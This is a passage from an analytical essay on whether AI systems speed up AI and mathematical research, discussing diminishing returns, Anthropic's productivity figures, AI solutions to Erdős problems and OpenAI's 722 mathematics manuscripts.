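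Anthropic has also tried the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which isn't about speed. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

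At 40 hours a week, the two people worked about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. They gained 0.29 percentage points per hour, compared with 0.12 for the agents. But at $150 an hour for the people's labor, each point they gained cost about $520, excluding their computing costs, while each point the agents gained cost about $190.

These averages again don't show how either side's returns changed over time. The score also can't rise above 100%, so the agents' gains had to shrink near the end, however many ideas were left. Anthropic adds that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and that people chose the problem and how to score it.

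### Growth spurts

Even a real acceleration caused by AI researchers could be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts."

Some parts of AI development have little room to improve, such as kernels that already use half of a chip's capacity. Others, such as the overall efficiency of training, have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving. Kernel improvements could therefore look like rapid progress at first, then slow as the kernels approach the chip's limit.

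A spurt can also end when further improvements to the same part make little difference to the whole. If training consists of two steps that each take half the compute, and AI researchers repeatedly double the efficiency of only one, each doubling saves half as much compute as the one before.

| Efficiency of the improved step | Efficiency of training as a whole | Gain from the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
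| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6% |

In this example, ideas for the improved step never get harder to find, but overall progress almost stops. Someone might expect explosive progress from the first doubling alone, or conclude from the last column alone that the field was running out of ideas. For the same reason, if a kernel takes up 5% of training time, making it 23% faster shortens training by only about 1%.

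AI agents will probably first improve the parts of AI research where results are easiest to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where tests are cheap, as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller gains where tests are expensive, as in designing new architectures. Early results therefore come disproportionately from the areas where agents do best.

Anthropic replies that most AI progress consists of small steps. New ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The speedrun partly supports this view. In METR's classification, contributions of shallow or moderate depth account for about 21 of the 31-fold speedup. But many of them applied techniques that other people had invented, and inventing new techniques became more important once contributors had used up the existing ones.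 AI researchers that were good only at small steps might soon run short of new ideas to refine.

AI systems are also getting better at judgements that are hard to check. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a human researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than its users. But the rise between models suggests that agents may not stay confined to the easiest parts of research.

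### The pace of research inside AI companies

If AI researchers can contribute this much, research at the companies that use them should be getting faster. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, but they give very different impressions of how much AI has sped up its research.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | over 80% | May 2026 |
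| Code added per engineer | 8 times as much as in 2024 | second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's own estimate of their output (median) | about 4 times as much as without AI | March 2026 |
| Share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26% | August 2026 |
| Overall speed of research | significantly faster, but not yet doubled | August 2026 |

The 26% figure, which Chan and colleagues cite from Anthropic, was 1% in March. The figure for overall speed comes from Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

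The measured effect is smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress. Anthropic says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates productivity, and it suspects its staff's estimate is somewhat too high. People may also write code faster without getting research results any faster if they have to wait for experiments or spend more time checking the code.

Simple arithmetic can reconcile most of the remaining figures. If AI completed 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast. Rapid automation could therefore produce only a modest speed-up even if ideas were not running out.

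For the same reason, the modest speed-up is not evidence for depletion. The rise from 1% to 26% measures how much of the existing work AI researchers can do, but not what each additional unit of their effort achieves, so it is not evidence that they escape depletion.

Companies could publish more useful data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that they track how they divide computing power and spending, how researchers use their time, and how people and AI compare in randomised trials.

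Human review could make even these data harder to interpret. Anthropic expects review to slow AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Each additional AI researcher would then add less because finished work was waiting for approval, even if good ideas were as plentiful as before.

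## Whether AI systems find ideas that people passed over

Cunningham and Shetty assume in their apple-picking model that people can reach every improvement an AI researcher can, but that may be wrong. People first took the ideas that were easy for people, and some of the rest may be easy for a searcher with other strengths. If so, a field can look exhausted to its experts while it still has many ideas that an AI researcher could easily find.

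### Easy for whom?

The table describes an invented field with eight ideas, each of which raises efficiency by the same percentage.

| Idea | Days of work for people | Days of work for an AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 1 |
| 7 | 64 | 4 |
| 8 | 128 | 16 |

People find the first four ideas in 15 days, and the next, idea 5, would take them 16 more. An AI researcher that joins at this point finds idea 6 in one day, so it looks 16 times as productive as people. Idea 7 then takes it 4 days and idea 8 takes 16. After these three discoveries, the AI has lost its lead, because only idea 5 is left and it would take the AI 32 days but people only 16.

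The last four ideas would take people 240 days working alone and the AI 53 days working alone. If people work on idea 5 while the AI works on the other three, they finish all four in 21 days.

If AI researchers can find ideas that people passed over, their lead over human researchers would start large and shrink as those ideas ran out. Under the two main explanations of falling research productivity, the lead would instead stay constant (depletion) or grow (human limits). If a field's progress speeds up when AI researchers take over, that is weaker evidence of human limits than it seems, because passed-over ideas would cause the same speedup for a while.

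The number of ideas that people passed over but AI researchers would find easily depends on how closely an idea's difficulty for AI matches its difficulty for people. If AI researchers find the same ideas hard as people do, there are no such ideas, and they start from the odds at which people stopped, as in Kortum's model. But if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated and people have found half of the ideas in a field, about half of the ideas that are easiest for AI remain, however many decades people spent searching.

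### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Mathematics offers the clearest test, because a proof needs no laboratory or training run and others can check it. Mathematicians also keep lists of unsolved problems. A problem can stay on a list because it is hard, because nobody has tried it, or because everybody has lost track of the solution.

The best-known list of problems for AI to attempt is Thomas Bloom's website, which has more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that Bloom had missed.

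This was embarrassing as a claim of discovery, but it is rather good evidence for the burden of knowledge. The person who maintains the list had overlooked ten published solutions, and a system with much wider reading found them. But finding an old proof only saves people from repeating work and doesn't advance the field.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) sets a stricter test. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures, looking for the most difficult and interesting. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 papers.

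A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought its total to five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (colouring infinite graphs) | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
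| 126 (prime factors of sums) | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (sets with distinct sums) | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 (trees inside graphs) | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (graphs that avoid a pattern) | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra's returns fell steeply. The official run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or one per $10,000. All attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, so the other three cost about $67,000 each. These figures somewhat exaggerate the fall, because Astra had already disproved problem 1 during the official run but went over the $300 limit, and because some of the later spending went to problems it had already solved.

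Luck explains little of the difference between problems. Astra solved two of them on every attempt and failed all 172 attempts on 56 others, so there seems to be a fairly sharp limit to which problems this model could solve at these budgets.

By 29 October, the number of problems solved by anyone had risen from 5 to 17, many of them thanks to a newer OpenAI model, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). So the 172 failures reflected the limits of Astra or its budget more than a lack of findable proofs. They may also reflect how much work it takes to write a proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

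### Hard or merely neglected?

Bloom had previously objected to using his website as a measure of AI progress. Many of the problems that AI solved first were obscure, he says, and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. People could probably have solved them if they had tried. Such successes show the value of cheap labour, but they are little evidence of whether AI researchers find different things easy than human researchers do.

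The 68 are different, because most of them have received a lot of attention in recent decades. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, in which no two selections have the same sum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best previous construction brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra showed that it can be as small as one likes.

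Problem 548 is the most striking case. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every possible tree with k points (a tree is a connected network without loops). Mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra's proof counts the links from the first point to later points, added up over every possible ordering of the points. In a network with m links, this total is 2m(n − 1)!. If some tree with k points is missing, an inductive argument shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n!, so m is at most (k − 2)n/2, which proves the conjecture. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

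Experts missed a short argument for sixty years, and Astra found it in 20 hours for $363. One would expect this if some ideas are easy for AI and hard for people, and it's difficult to reconcile with a single ranking of ideas from easy to hard. But Astra found the proof in only one of three attempts, so finding it wasn't trivial for AI either.

People may have missed some results because they expected the opposite. Erdős and his co-authors suspected that the graphs in problem 74 existed, and Astra proved that they don't. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The mathematician Levent Alpöge said he found a counterexample to the famous Jacobian conjecture with Claude Fable 5. If experts believe a statement, they try to prove it, and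 a counterexample can go unnoticed even if it isn't especially hard to find. A system that routinely tries both directions would find it. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but if it's right, AI systems and people would differ in what they find for a reason unrelated to how much either has read.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had given its AI agents 4,000 problems, so they at least partly solved about 9%. The average solution took the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by a model that OpenAI sells. If the failures took equally long, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours per success.

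OpenAI is the only source for those costs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to the company, a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results.

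The results have been only partly checked. At release, 127 of the 372 came with Lean code. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share of main results with a Lean version at about 42%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of those without Lean proofs may contain serious errors.

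Even a Lean proof needs some checking. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that they found the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper.

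Mathematicians disagree about the depth of the October results, partly because they are still trying to read them. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says where a certain function can be zero and thereby how regularly prime numbers occur. Earlier proofs ruled out zeros only in a region that keeps narrowing, while the new proof rules them out in a strip of constant width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human would get "an instant Fields Medal" for it, according to Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one editor told a colleague that a paper on a favourite problem of his would have gone "straight into the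 bin".

A badly written proof can contain deep mathematics, but the poor writing makes the discovery less useful to later research. In a recombination model such as Weitzman's, a new idea is valuable both in itself and as material for further ideas. Twenty-eight Fields medallists warned in September, before this release, that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. If people can't extract the method from a 100-page proof, they learn the answer but can't use the method in later work, although other AI systems might still be able to.

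In Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, compared the change to a man who has spent his life learning to survive in a rainforest and then discovers an enormous resort right beside him. The comparison fits the idea that people passed over a stock of ideas, because the resort was there all along.

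OpenAI could test whether the comparison is right, because it has a list of 4,000 problems and knows which ones its model solved. If the model succeeded less often on problems that people had already put more effort into, AI and people would be drawing largely on the same easy ideas. If past effort made no difference, they would be drawing largely on different ones. But the company hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve, and Sutherland has criticised it for that.

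*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a ranking by which the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems. That is 18% of a list of famous problems, compared with 9% of everything OpenAI tried. This is only rough evidence, because the two lists may overlap only partly and importance isn't the same as difficulty. Still, the figures don't suggest that the model did well mainly on problems people hadn't looked at.

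### Distant fields and other people's ideas

If people missed ideas mainly because their expertise was narrow, the best AI discoveries should combine results from distant fields. The Erdős solutions show little sign of this. Bloom describes the argument for problem 74 and all three of Astra's proofs for problem 126 as elementary, and the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is a counting argument. Problem 1 comes closest. Astra used matrices to build its sets of numbers, and Bloom found it more natural to think of the construction in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. But mathematicians commonly encounter both tools.

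However, the test favours elementary proofs. A proof that relies on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library must also include a proof of that theorem, which may use up the $300. The unit-distance proof needed 1.2 million lines of Lean for this reason. So although none of Astra's five solutions was a cross-field discovery, this is only mild evidence against the importance of breadth.

Earlier results by Astra look more like the work of a well-read mathematician. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solutions or major steps on long-standing problems. The company initially said that none of the problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. If they are right, the model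 applied new human methods to old problems before people did. That is a benefit of wide reading, but it depends on someone continuing to develop new methods.

Credit for Navier–Stokes is also disputed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

In a similar case in biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had already done much of the searching, and the resources Claude used for its part can't be compared with what people would have needed for the whole discovery. The entry for this discovery in the AI column of the table of ideas is unknown.

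### From proofs to AI algorithms

People have probably passed over ideas in AI research too. Karpathy's agent found some in code he knew well, though most improvements of this kind seem to be more tedious than difficult for people. The larger question is whether AI software also contains simple ideas that experts have looked for and missed, like the Erdős–Sós proof.

AI research has had less time to build up a stock of ideas that people passed over. Mathematicians had worked on problem 1 for 95 years, while the transformer is less than ten years old. In the invented field with eight ideas, an AI researcher that joined on the first day would have had no lead, because its easiest idea and people's easiest idea both took one day. It had a lead because it joined after people had used up their easy ideas. If AI research still has many ideas that are easy for people, AI researchers should start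 with a smaller lead there than in old branches of mathematics.

Failed ideas also take more compute to test in AI research. OpenAI could accept failure on 91% of its problems because each attempt used only reasoning, but many of the failed ideas in AI research would each have required a training run. AI researchers might therefore have plenty of easy ideas but lack the chips to identify them.

Some of the October results do concern algorithms. One is a theoretically faster way to multiply matrices, the calculation that takes up most of the computing in AI. The number of steps for two n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25, compared with n^3 for the method taught in schools. But thezvi reports that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice, so it hasn't raised algorithmic efficiency. The formula ignores overheads that can outweigh the savings at any realistic size.

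On 26 October OpenAI claimed a potentially more important result, an algorithm that counts the solutions to certain logical puzzles much faster than computer scientists thought possible. If correct, it would refute a 1999 hypothesis that hundreds of papers rely on. According to Inc. Russia, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped develop the hypothesis, are checking the claim with Ryan Williams of MIT. Even if the claim holds up, programs that solve such puzzles may not get faster, for the same reason as with matrices.

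AI researchers also have to decide what to work on. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not find them, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it. Inventing the transformer was not a well-posed problem, unlike proving a conjecture or making a given training run cheaper.

A stock of ideas that people passed over would give AI research a burst of progress without changing β. If the burst doubled algorithmic efficiency three times, the same chips could run eight times as many AI researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 2, the next doubling would then be 64 times as hard as one before the burst, and progress would slow to an eighth of its earlier pace. With β = 0.5, the next doubling would be only 2.8 times as hard, and progress would be almost three times as fast as before.

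A more capable model can also replenish the stock of passed-over ideas that AI is able to find, as in Cunningham and Shetty's account. Five weeks after Epoch published Astra's results on the Erdős problems, OpenAI's October release included solutions to several that Astra had failed to solve.
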